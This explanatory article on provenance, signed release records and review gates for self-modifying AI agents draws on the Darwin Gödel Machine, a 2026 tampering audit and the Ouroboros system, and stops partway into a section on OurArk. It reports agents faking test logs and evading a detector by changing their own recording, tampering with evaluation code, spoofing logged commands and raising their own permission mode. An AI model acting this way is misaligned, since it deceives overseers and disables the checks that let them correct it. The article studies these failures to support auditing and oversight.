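# Release records for self-modifying AI agents: provenance, reproducible builds and signatures

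## What a release record must establish when an agent changes itself

An AI agent is a large language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. It chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, observes the result and chooses again. A self-modifying agent can use its tools to edit the code, prompts, tools, memory rules or model settings that govern its later runs. A release record is the signed set of statements that describes one version of such an agent. It covers what the version consists of, which version it came from, who built, tested and approved it, and what the operator should restore if it fails.

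Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, put the idea in formal terms. They write an agent system as Π = (Γ, {ψ}, {C}, {W}), where Γ is the control flow, ψ the underlying model, C the context (prompts and memory) and W the set of tools. Self-modification is then a function

f(Π, τ, r) = Π′

which takes the current system, the trajectory τ of what it did and the feedback r it received, and returns a new system. The survey counts an update only if it persists and changes how the agent acts, so obeying an instruction for the length of one conversation does not qualify. It also requires that the update aim at better performance. An auditor can drop that last condition, since an edit that makes the agent worse needs a record at least as much. What the record has to do is pin down Π′, tie it to Π, and keep enough of τ and r to explain the step between them.

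In 2025, Gao and colleagues still described fully autonomous self-evolution as an aspiration. By October 2026, *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) reported that frontier coding agents generate parts of their own code and configuration.

### The four parts of an agent

The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: code, prompts, tools, permissions and memory handling. It excludes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The model's name alone is very little help in identifying the agent. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of mobile-app programming in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another.

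It helps if a release record splits the harness into two parts and also covers the weights and the state, because these four parts change in different ways and leave different evidence.

Harness code is ordinary software, made up of the tools, the permission checks and the loop that calls the model. Reviewers can read a change to it line by line and test it.

Text covers prompts, standing rules and skills (written procedures that the agent loads when a task needs them). Text is easy to read, but its effect is hard to predict because the model may or may not follow an instruction, whereas a permission check in code blocks the action outright. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that changes to prompts, models or interfaces can affect behaviour that developers had already accepted.

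Weights are a large file of numbers that no reviewer can usefully read. State is what a running agent accumulates, such as memories, logs, queues and credentials, and is separate from the released parts.

The line between text and state is blurry. Gao and colleagues put prompts and memory together in C, which makes some sense. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a system in which harnesses for software-security agents improve themselves. An edit in that system can add a memory note that every agent in the harness will see, and such a note works as a prompt wherever it is stored. A reasonable test is whether later runs load the item by default. If they do, it belongs in the release and needs the same review as a prompt.

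Most self-modification in recent systems happens in code and text. An edit in *Reinforcement Building* can create, rewrite or delete an agent along with its instructions, tools and step budget, and can choose which agent receives the task. One of the resulting harnesses contains a 384-line tool that rebuilds the program under repair and reruns the attack against it. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) lets an editing agent add, modify or remove harness components but makes the verifier and the model configuration read-only, so the agent cannot improve its score by disabling the verifier or swapping in another model. The agent in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) can change less. It writes natural-language rules for itself while the model stays fixed, and its tools cannot reach the evaluator or the record of accepted rules.

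An agent can also change its weights through training. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, separates agents that evolve through language alone, with frozen weights, from methods that use reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning to write experience into the weights. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists refining the model's parameters as one of four main directions of self-evolution, alongside memory, tools and workflow. Training produces a new weights file, so the release record must also cover the training data and training code.

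### Version 41 becomes version 42

Suppose a mail-order company runs an agent that answers questions about deliveries, using a model whose weights are stored on the company's own machines. In version 41, the agent's order-search tool fails on customers with long histories. The agent rewrites the tool to fetch orders in batches, adds a sentence to its system prompt about how to read the new output, and submits the two edits as version 42. Nothing else changes. The company, the agent and the digests below are invented.

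A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If any bit of the file changes, the digest changes. A manifest lists the components of a release with a digest for each:

| Component | Version 41 | Version 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop and permission checks (code) | 7d20… | 7d20… |
| Order-search tool (code) | 91ce… | 4fb8… |
| System prompt (text) | c603… | 2a9d… |
| Model weights | e85a… | e85a… |
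| Digest of the manifest itself | 30f7… | b41c… |

Anyone with both manifests can see, without opening any files, that two components changed and two did not. The short value in the last row identifies the whole release. The table omits state because state changes by the minute. A record can at most include the digest of a snapshot taken at a stated time.

A signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for given data and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the company's release manager signs the digest b41c…, the signature covers every file on the list. It shows who vouched for which bytes, but not whether the software behaves well.

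A bare signature is also ambiguous. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a specification for software supply-chain security, points out that a signature made directly on a file might indicate who produced it or that it is fit for some purpose, so the signer and verifier have to agree on which is meant. An attestation removes this ambiguity by stating the claim explicitly. It is a signed statement about an artifact identified by its digest, for instance that the evaluation team ran a named test suite on release b41c… and obtained a given score.

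The internet standard *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, June 2026) quotes two official definitions of "attestation". In one, it is a statement, based on somebody's decision, that something fulfils specified requirements. In the other, a machine signs measurements held securely in hardware so that a remote party can check them, which provides evidence about what is running.

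Provenance is a statement of which source, inputs and build process produced an artifact. The provenance for version 42 should name version 41 as the parent version, the one the release directly derives from, and identify the agent as the author of the two edits.

A reader who has the provenance must still trust the builder's account unless the build is reproducible. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, the standard reference, defines a build as reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the artifacts. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, uses "verified" only for a build that an independent party has repeated. When several such parties repeat a build, they can agree on the correct output and treat any deviation as suspect.

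The company can make the packaging of version 42 reproducible, starting from the saved tool and the saved prompt. It cannot count on getting the same two edits by running version 41 again on the same complaint, because a language model may give different answers to the same request. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes its author's own agent software, which handles this by storing every model response and serving the stored copy during a replay. The replay shows how the edits came about, but it relies on the stored responses, and a fresh run of the agent may still produce different edits.

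### How a log proves that an entry is present

A company that regretted approving version 42 might delete the signed approval, or show one manifest to its auditor and another to its customers. A transparency log guards against this. It is a public append-only list, and those who check it can detect whether its operator has deleted or altered an entry. Birkholz and colleagues compare registering a statement in such a log to a notary's procedure. The log's operator checks the signature, applies a published policy, adds the statement and returns a receipt.

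The receipt contains an inclusion proof, which lets an auditor confirm that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. Suppose the log holds eight entries and the manifest of version 42 is the third. The log's software computes a digest of each entry, then a digest of each neighbouring pair of digests, and repeats the pairing until one digest remains. The operator signs this final digest, called the root.

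1. Compute the digest of entry 3 from the manifest in hand.
2. Take the digest of entry 4 from the log, and compute the digest of the pair.
3. Take the digest that covers entries 1 and 2, and compute the digest that covers entries 1 to 4.
4. Take the digest that covers entries 5 to 8, and compute the root.
5. Compare the result with the signed root. If they match, the log contains exactly this manifest.

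The log supplied three digests for eight entries, the same number as in the standard's sample proof. Each doubling of the log adds one layer to the structure and one digest to the proof, so a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n digests, rounded up. For a million entries that is 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Quipu-Log, the manual of a small logging project, gives the size of that proof as 640 bytes, at 32 bytes per digest.

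An auditor can detect changes to a log's old entries only by comparing the log with a root saved earlier. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures*, which explains the logs behind website certificates, warns that an operator could alter an old entry and recompute the entire structure around it. An auditor with a saved root can demand a consistency proof, which shows that the present log contains the earlier one unchanged, with all new entries after it.

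An approval in the log may also be out of date. The log may hold both the approval of version 42 and a later statement that withdraws it, and a valid inclusion proof for the approval does not reveal the withdrawal. The auditor therefore has to read everything the log holds about the agent. Even then, as Birkholz and colleagues put it, transparency does not prevent dishonest issuers but holds them accountable afterwards.

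### What an auditor would ask

An auditor who visits the mail-order company some months later will want answers to seven questions. A complete record has more than seven fields, but each field helps answer one of them.

1. What is version 42? The manifest answers this, provided that it lists every part that governs behaviour. A manifest of code alone would show the new tool and miss the new prompt.
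2. What did it come from? The record should give the digest of version 41, the two edits, and the failed searches that led to them.
3. Can somebody else rebuild it? They need the saved source, the build environment and the instructions.
4. Who tested it? The test result has to carry the digest of the exact version tested. If the agent corrected its prompt after the test, the result belongs to a draft that nobody released.
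5. Who approved it? The name should belong to a person or body whose account the agent cannot use.
6. Is it what is running? Answering this takes a measurement of the live system, which the company can compare with the manifest.
7. What can the company restore? Version 41 is the obvious rollback target, the version named in advance for this purpose. Its files may be intact while the memories and queues have moved on.

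The sixth question can have two correct answers at once, because two versions of an agent can run at the same time. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic released updates to Claude Research, a system in which a lead agent directs several others. An update could reach agents that were halfway through a task, so the team ran the old and new versions side by side and gradually moved traffic to the new one. An auditor might have found version 41 still running an hour after the release of version 42. That would not have been a fault, as long as the record allowed for the overlap.

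### Three kinds of unreviewed change

An unreviewed change is a difference between what is running and what the reviewers approved, or an edit released without the required approval. It can happen in three ways, some of which are easier to detect from the record than others.

The agent may skip review. Version 41 has an account that can write to the company's code repository, and it pushes the new prompt directly to the branch used for releases. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* treats automated accounts as a known weak point and recommends that two people, not counting the account itself, review every change such an account makes. It also describes a company that exempts every file ending in .md from review as documentation. An attacker in that example has to disguise a program as a help file to exploit the rule. A self-modifying agent could exploit it without a disguise, because its instructions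 may well be .md files already. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads its standing instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md. Skipped review is the easiest of the three to find afterwards, because the auditor can check the edits between two versions against the list of approvals.

A reviewer can also miss an edit inside a larger change. Suppose the new order-search tool fetches orders in batches but also returns "no orders found" whenever the database fails to respond. The agent's error rate falls, the reviewer sees forty lines about batching, and version 42 is released with valid digests and signatures. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) suggests that this risk is more than theoretical. Its audit of released materials from four self-improving systems and one automated-research system found tampering in the harness changes of all five. In the two systems with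 the longest runs, some early tampering remained in the ancestry of the final agents across dozens of iterations, even though the edits were all on record. The best language-model auditors were good at distinguishing tampered edits from benign ones in a purpose-built test set, but much less accurate at naming the type of tampering.

Harm is even harder to see when it is spread over several releases. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, later gives a new tool write access, and then disables the approval that governed the tool. A reviewer might approve each step on its own. Recording parent versions helps because an auditor can then compare version 42 with version 30 as easily as with version 41.

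Finally, the live system can change after release. Suppose reviewers approve version 42, and a week later a person or the agent itself edits the prompt on the server. The release record still describes version 42 accurately, but customers are now using something different. Comparing digests exposes the change at once, but only if someone computes them on the running system. Tools hosted by other companies are a particular problem because they can change after the agent's operator has vetted them and still be trusted. Security researchers call this a rug pull.

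Who writes the record matters most for live changes. An agent that can disable an approval can also leave that fact out of its own log. Gertler and colleagues therefore want changes recorded where they take effect, in storage the agent cannot write to, and then compared with an independent observation of the configuration. Even protected storage may hold false entries. They cite an investigation of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations of July 2026, in which agents had shared techniques for making the recorded command differ from the command that ran. The investigators found such spoofing, all of it small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They also saw attempts to alter earlier entries but did not establish that any had succeeded.

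## The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive of parent versions

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a research system from 2025 in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own harness while the model inside it stays the same. The system keeps every working version in an archive, linked to its parent. The researchers built the archive to help find better agents. A year later, outsiders also used it to work out when suspected faults had entered the final agent and how long they had remained.

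The Darwin Gödel Machine is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for most changes to a practical AI agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with benchmark tests. "Darwin" refers to the idea, taken from evolution, of keeping many lines of descent and branching from any of them.

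### How the archive grows

The archive starts with a single agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing, creating and overwriting files. In each iteration, the system chooses a parent, the parent edits its own code to make a child, and the system tests the child on a benchmark. The main experiments ran for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent.

To choose a parent, the system gives every agent in the archive a weight:

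w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its share of the total weight. The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. Three invented agents show the effect:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
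|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 35% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17% |

Agent A has the best score but already has four children, so B is more likely to be chosen as a parent. Even C has about a one-in-six chance. The rule excludes only agents with a perfect score.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code, its log from a failed benchmark task and the test results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request like those software developers file for each other. The parent carries out the request on its own code, producing the child. Because the models' output varies from run to run, an auditor who wants to recover a particular child needs the saved diff, a line-by-line list of what the edit removed and added.

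The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each child in stages to save money. Every child first attempts ten tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python software projects. Those that can still edit code attempt 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive then attempts another 140. Testing on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, follows a similar but shorter sequence.

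A child can enter the archive much more easily than it can qualify for the longest test. It has to run and be able to edit a codebase, but it does not have to beat its parent. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children could edit code. The ancestry of the best final agent includes two children that scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. No person approves an edit before the child enters the archive, although some later systems require human and model review before a commit.

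### The gains of 2025

The starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, and the best final agent solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, their scores were 14.2% and 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. These scores are now of historical interest because the models behind them date from 2024 and early 2025.

In comparison runs, the SWE-bench score reached only 23.0% when each working child replaced its predecessor, and 39.7% when the system always branched from the best agent. Old and mediocre versions were therefore worth keeping for performance alone. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey from July 2026, describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that relies even more on ancestry. It guides its search with a score for an agent's clade, meaning the agent together with its descendants. Computing that score requires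 a record of which agents descend from which.

It is less clear how general the improvements were. When Zhang and colleagues ran their best SWE-bench agent with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, against 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. With the same change of model, the Polyglot agent scored 36.8% against 35.6%, hardly a difference. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested other self-improving harnesses on tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark that they had not seen during their evolution, and found no significant gain. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen evolved agents and found that every one had gained some tasks and lost others. Storing the results for each task, for both parent and child, in the release record would show losses that a single score would conceal.

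### What the archive can prove about an edit

A reader can check a parent link against the published diffs. One early edit in the SWE-bench run allowed the agent to view selected lines of a file. A later edit, which produced agent 24, removed the command for overwriting whole files and added one that replaces a single exact piece of text. Git, the version-control program behind the diffs, prints a shortened digest of a file before and after each change. For the file-editing tool, the digests are:

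| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| View selected lines | 59137ee | 16ae521 |
| Replace exact text (agent 24) | 16ae521 | 757f5c2 |

The second edit starts from the file that the first one produced. Seven characters of the digest are enough to match records that nobody has forged, but a forger could construct a different file with the same seven. A release record therefore needs the full digest and a signature over it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, also used a published DGM change to the editing tool to test a protocol for controlling what successor agents may do.

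Who writes the parent link also matters. In DGM, the code that selects parents and maintains the archive is outside the part the agent can edit. An agent that stays within those limits can change its tools and instructions but not its recorded parent.

Logs that come from the agent itself are weaker evidence. Sakana AI developed the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, and its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes an agent that wrote a false log of tests it had never run. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later took it as evidence that its code changes had passed the tests.

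The researchers then ran DGM for 150 iterations to fix this fault. Agent 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its ancestry. It had changed how the harness recorded tool use, so the detector could no longer detect the fault, which was still there. Agent 96 had made real progress but scored 1.67, so anyone who picked a release by score would have picked the wrong agent. Sakana AI fairly credits the traceable lineage with making the trick easy to catch, but someone still had to read the diff.

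According to the same account, the developers' reviews found changes "focused solely on improving coding capabilities". A later audit of the released records was less reassuring.

### How the 2026 audit measured tampering

The audit *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, September 2026) defines harness tampering as an edit that creates an illusory gain, or breaks an integrity constraint, without making the agent more capable. The definition depends on what an edit does, so an agent can tamper without planning to deceive.

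The audit classifies each such edit by the functional role of the altered code and by the obligation that the edit violates. The five roles include execution, evaluation and recording. The seven obligations include authorization, provenance, completeness, procedural integrity (keeping to the required procedure) and representational fidelity (reporting what actually happened). Agent 114's edit would fall under recording, and it arguably violated completeness, because the log no longer contained something that the detector needed.

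To test how well language models can spot tampering, the researchers planted matched pairs of edits, one tampered and one benign, in real changes from the runs of self-improving agents. The auditing model received the whole diff, including the planted edits, and the affected files as they were before the change.

The auditors had two tasks. In classification, they judged particular lines that the researchers pointed out, and Claude Opus 5 did best, with 90.4% accuracy. In localization, they had to find the tampered lines without help, which is closer to what a reviewer of a real release does. For localization, recall is the share of planted tampering that the auditor found, and the false-positive rate is the share of planted benign edits that it wrongly flagged.

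| Auditor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, with training for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% |

The small Qwen model has high recall mainly because it flags almost everything, including four out of five benign edits. It might serve as a first filter, but a reviewer who relied on it would soon stop reading its alerts. Wang, Zhang and Shao chose Luna for the real runs. It missed a quarter of the planted tampering but cost about 3% as much as Sol on this task.

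### What the auditor flagged in real runs

The audit covered DGM and three other self-improving systems. ADAS uses a fixed agent to design other agents, and AFlow automates the design of agent workflows. HyperAgents extends DGM by also making the procedure that proposes edits editable. A fifth system, ScientistOne, does automated research. It served as a boundary case because its agents change their workspaces and shared settings but do not evolve a harness.

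| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The kind of tampering varied with the design of the system. In DGM, 30% of findings concerned recording. In HyperAgents, 59% concerned evaluation, probably in code inside the agent, such as code for checking its own answers or comparing its own versions. This interpretation assumes that the agent could not change the parts that *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists as off limits to it, which include the evaluator, the task data and the underlying model.

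Such tampering can still do harm. One agent in the HyperAgents experiments built a tracker that stores each generation's score and calculates whether performance is improving, and later edits draw on this information. A misleading tracker could misdirect many of those edits without changing the official score.

These findings do not directly contradict the developers' reviews. Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence of "harmful or malicious behavior", and the audit's definition covers much behavior that is neither. For instance, an agent might drop part of a log to save space, with no aim beyond solving more coding tasks. A human reader looking for malice could overlook this.

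### How many of the findings are false alarms?

Luna's false-positive rate applies to a single edit, while the headline percentages apply to whole iterations, each of which may contain many edits. If an iteration contains k benign edits and Luna misjudges each one independently with probability 0.063, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.063)^k

With ten edits, the chance is about 48%. Ten is realistic, since the change that produced agent 24 alters the editing tool in seven places and adds two test files. With fifteen benign edits per iteration, the chance rises to about 62%, close to the 63.1% for DGM. A run with no tampering could therefore produce a figure like DGM's.

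The reported rate may be less inflated than this calculation suggests. The benign edits in the test were counterparts to tampered ones and may be harder to judge than ordinary code, in which case Luna would raise fewer false alarms on real changes. Its mistakes may also cluster within a diff, so they would affect fewer iterations. Luna also misses some tampering, so the true rate could even be higher than the reported one. These numbers can't establish how large the inflation is, or whether there is any.

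If every finding were an independent false alarm at the 6.3% rate, some iterations would have several findings by chance and others would have none. ADAS averaged 1.12 findings per iteration, so at least 31% of its iterations should have had none, but only 15.4% did. For HyperAgents, the expected minimum is 38% and the actual share was 26.4%. Independent false alarms alone therefore do not explain the results for those two systems, although an auditor that tends to name about one problem per diff might produce the same even spread. DGM averaged 1.18 findings per iteration, so at least 30% of its iterations should have had none. The actual share was 36.9%, which is compatible with false alarms.

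Wang, Zhang and Shao also checked a sample of Luna's localization results by hand, to see whether its performance on planted edits carried over to natural ones, and described the check in their supplementary materials. The published rates are still counts of what Luna flagged, so they justify reading the diffs but are a poor basis for saying that 63.1% of DGM's iterations involved tampering.

### Following a fault through its ancestors

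For anyone about to release an agent, the number of faults left in the final version matters more than the number that ever occurred. To estimate the number left, the researchers took the agent the system would have chosen as best at each iteration and followed its parent links back to the starting agent. They counted only the findings on that path that were still active.

In both DGM and HyperAgents, some findings from the first ten iterations were still active at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. This is not very surprising, because parent selection rewards benchmark scores and so doesn't penalize a branch for a fault that doesn't lower its score. The averages of 3.5 and 5.2 depend on Luna's judgement as much as the percentages do, but an auditor can check them with far less work because the parent links limit the check to the edits on one path.

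If someone can write a test for the fault, the auditor can check even fewer versions. Suppose there are 64 edits between the starting agent and the release, and the fault persisted once it was introduced. The auditor tests the middle version. If it has the fault, the fault entered in the first half of the edits, and otherwise in the second. Repeating this on the remaining half each time identifies the edit in six tests, since 2⁶ is 64.

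The same links can also be followed from a parent to its descendants. Agent 24 became the ancestor of a large part of the DGM archive. If its new text-replacement command had contained a fault, every descendant that kept the command would have inherited it. An operator could use the links to list the versions at risk and choose a rollback target from before the fault, rather than an older version that also has it.

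The published run materials for ADAS lack the links needed to reconstruct which versions descended from which. The audit flagged a larger share of iterations in ADAS than in any other system, but it could not determine how many of those findings reached the final agent. Comparing the versions' code might suggest a lineage, but similar code can also arise independently.

The archive also omits children that can no longer edit code, because DGM discards them. They made up nearly half of all children in the SWE-bench run, so an auditor who wants to know what the agent attempted must look for them in the experiment's logs. HyperAgents logs failures along with prompts, tool calls and diffs, and its developers have released those logs for auditing.

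HyperAgents is harder to trace through parent links because its editing procedure can read the entire archive, not only the parent. *Hyperagents* includes a memory entry in which an agent plans to combine the critical reasoning of generation 55 with the better balance of generation 64. If those generations are on different branches, a single parent link will lead back to only one of them, and the record won't show the origin of a fault copied from the other. The release record for such an agent should name the direct parent and every other version whose code, results or memories the agent read while making the edit.

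## Reviewed self-edits in Ouroboros and OurArk

The Darwin Gödel Machine can edit itself without approval. Two systems published in the summer of 2026, Ouroboros and OurArk, add an approval step. Ouroboros is a coding agent that has been changing its own harness since February 2026. A panel of language models reviews the changes. OurArk is a framework for personal agents in which a human decides whether to merge each change.

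*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes software with two parts. A launcher and supervisor start the agent, watch its processes and can halt it. Everything else, including the tools, prompts and review logic, is in a Git repository that the agent can edit. Once the agent commits a change, its later tasks run on the new code.

### The commit path

A commit is a saved version of the repository. Before making one, the agent stages its edits, which means marking exactly what the commit will contain. Ouroboros then goes through five steps.

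1. Ordinary code, with no model involved, runs preflight checks on version numbers, data boundaries and code size.
2. The software computes a digest of the staged diff. The developers call this a fingerprint.
3. A panel of language models reviews the diff against the agent's constitution, a document of numbered principles that is always in the agent's context. The panel has a quorum, a minimum number of reviewers, and a result from fewer cannot count as a clean pass.
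4. The software computes the digest again and aborts if it has changed.
5. If the digests match and the panel has passed the change, the software makes the commit.

According to Joi Lab's April 2026 project documentation, *Ouroboros*, the panel had three members in version 5.3.0. Another model, the scope reviewer, read the whole repository. It could detect, for example, that a change to one tool would break another tool outside the diff.

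The agent's owner can now switch off the scope reviewer, which runs in the "max" setting but not in "low", while the panel runs in both. An earlier version could also skip the scope review automatically, issuing a warning, when a limit of 800,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) was exceeded, according to the change history in *ouroboros desktop*, the documentation for version 4.18.3. An agent that keeps adding code would eventually cross such a limit. The longest-running Ouroboros agent had 175,755 lines of code by August, or about 1.8 million tokens at roughly ten tokens per line.

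A release record should list which reviews ran, since "passed review" could mean either arrangement. Ouroboros stores the setting with the evidence for each reviewed change.

### Why Ouroboros checks the digest twice

Files can change while reviewers are reading them. Suppose the mail-order company's agent sends version 42 through this path. The staged change, forty lines of batching code, has the digest 6ac1…, and three models start reviewing it. Meanwhile, a background task of the same agent adds a line to the order-search tool and stages it. All three reviewers approve the forty lines they read. Before committing, the software computes the digest again, gets d90e… instead of 6ac1…, and stops. Without this second check, the commit would include the unreviewed line, and the record would still show unanimous approval.

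The approval is therefore tied to exact bytes rather than to a file name or a summary of the change. Ouroboros applies the same rule between attempts, so any new write invalidates the earlier review evidence.

Human reviewers also need to inspect the staged diff just before a commit, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises. Plain `git diff` omits staged changes and the contents of new files, so a reviewer who relies on it may approve changes they have not seen.

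The digest also has to cover the files' contents. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a runtime for coding agents that uses metadata to decide which files an agent has changed, and acknowledges that a deliberate edit can escape detection. In that system, the hidden edit is left out of the commit. The result could be worse in a review gate built on the same comparison, which might treat an altered file as the one the reviewers had approved. Checking metadata is faster, but reading every file in a 1,000-file repository three times took only 542 milliseconds, far less time than a model needs to review a change.

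A digest of the contents still leaves two gaps. First, the contents could change between the second check and the commit. This window is much shorter than the review, and a system can close it by building the commit from the same stored snapshot that it checked. Second, a diff describes only a change, so the same forty lines applied to a different parent version would give a different agent. A release record should therefore also tie the approval to the resulting commit. The commit's identifier is enough for this, because Git computes it from the full set of files and the parent's identifier.

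### Edit modes and protected files

The owner also chooses how much of itself the agent may edit:

| Mode | Ordinary files | Protected files |
|---|---|---|
| Light | No edits | No edits |
| Advanced | Edits with review | No edits |
| Pro | Edits with review | Edits with review |

The protected files are mostly those that control the agent or its releases. In April 2026 Joi Lab listed the constitution, the safety files, the definitions of the interfaces between components, the automated test workflow, the build scripts, part of the launcher's start-up code and the supervisor's code for Git operations. An agent that could rewrite the Git code without review might change how commits happen, and the digest check would then offer little protection.

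A mode is only useful if the agent cannot change it. During one task in April, the agent demonstrated a way to raise its own mode. On 26 April, the developers released a fix that locks the mode at start-up and refuses any later request from the agent to raise it. For edits made before that date, an auditor should not assume that the mode the owner chose was in force. The record for each commit needs to include the mode that actually applied, ideally written by the supervisor.

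A deeper problem is that the Ouroboros agent can change its own review logic, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent can't change the code that selects parents. The gate in one version of Ouroboros approves the next version, which may contain a different gate, so a weakened gate could approve further weakening. The constitution helps by requiring an extra review of the plan before the agent changes the bounds of review, but the same repository holds the code for reviews. An auditor would need to know which version of the gate approved each change, and would do well to start with the commits that altered the gate.

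### Version numbers, model routing and restores

Every Ouroboros commit must raise the version number. An earlier rule required a new version only for significant changes, but the developers removed that condition in April because it was ambiguous. Two different states of the code should now never share a number. Each release also has a tag, a Git label that points to one commit, and the build scripts will not package anything without a tag that matches the version. According to *Ouroboros*, the documentation for version 5.8.1, updates pin the exact identifier of the commit to install.

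The version number is only a label. Someone with enough access could move the tag to a different commit, and a reader who knew only the number would not notice, so the release record should also give the digest.

Changes to model routing, which determines which model answers which kind of request, need a record even when no code changes. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that moving a task to another provider or model can make the agent more capable, alter what it refuses to do, expose it to more hidden instructions in the text it reads and multiply its costs, all behind the same interface. Ouroboros therefore treats routing as an audited configuration change and stores the routing with the evidence for each reviewed edit. This is a good idea because two agents that differ only in routing would look identical in a manifest of code and prompts. However, for a model hosted elsewhere, Ouroboros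 records only the route, and the provider may change the weights behind it.

Restoring an earlier reviewed version needs no new review. The exemption makes sense in an emergency, when the review system itself may be broken. But the reviewers approved the old version before anyone had found its faults. An owner who restored a version from before 26 April would bring back the flaw that let the agent raise its own mode. The record should treat each restore as a separate release and list who started it and which fixes it removed.

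### Hope, February to August 2026

Hope is the longest-running publicly documented Ouroboros agent. About 3,600 people have talked to it through seven channels, including web chat, voice and email. They can point out faults and suggest features, but Hope decides which changes to pursue, and public messages cannot directly trigger a commit.

Some users noticed that Hope occasionally sent the same message twice. The agent traced the fault and added a check for duplicates, which passed review. In another case, its reviews of its own code kept failing because the material no longer fit into the reviewing model's context. Hope replaced the code that assembles this material with a version that ranks files by their number of connections to other files. The edit was sensible, but the agent had rewritten the rule for what its reviewer is shown, and a release record should flag that sort of change.

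By 6 August 2026, Hope had run for 161 days and made 1,085 self-modifying commits, nearly seven a day. The agent wrote 94.2% of the commits. It had made 1,522 reviewed attempts at self-edits, and the recent block rate was 63.5%.

The block rate covers a different window from the totals. The attempts and commits run from February, whereas the block rate is "recent", and Razzhigaev and colleagues do not give its dates. It cannot describe the whole period if every commit came from a reviewed attempt. With 63.5% of 1,522 attempts blocked, only about 556 would have passed, roughly half the number of commits. If each of the 1,085 commits had needed one passing attempt, the panel would have blocked

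1,522 − 1,085 = 437

attempts, or 29%. So either the block rate has risen a great deal, or many commits never entered the count of reviewed attempts. Restores are one possible reason, and a count that began after February is another.

These two explanations would mean very different things to an auditor, and the published totals don't show which one applies. Outsiders cannot recount the review figures because they come from a redacted export of the deployment's records. The totals also depend on what counts as one attempt. In April the developers fixed a fault in the desktop software that gave a single attempt several numbers. Hope runs on its own line of the code, and it is unclear whether its count ever had the same problem.

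It is tempting to read a high block rate as proof of a strict gate. It may be, but weak edits would have the same effect, and a blocked edit can come back. Suppose the panel catches a particular flaw nine times out of ten, and the agent submits the same flawed edit five times. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that it gets through at least once is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Since April, Ouroboros has guarded against this by keeping a list of unresolved findings from blocked attempts and requiring a preliminary reviewer to give a verdict on each before the agent tries again. The release record should include the failed reviews as well as the one that passed, or readers won't know that earlier attempts failed.

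The project's benchmark results come from other versions. Ouroboros scored 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of difficult command-line tasks, or 86.74% after an audit removed one success gained by a shortcut. The developers ran the benchmark on a frozen version with self-editing turned off, while Hope continued to change separately. The score is therefore good evidence about the frozen version but provides little evidence about Hope as it was in August.

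### How OurArk creates a descendant

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Code Is the Body*, divide an OurArk agent into three parts:

A = (B, S, R)

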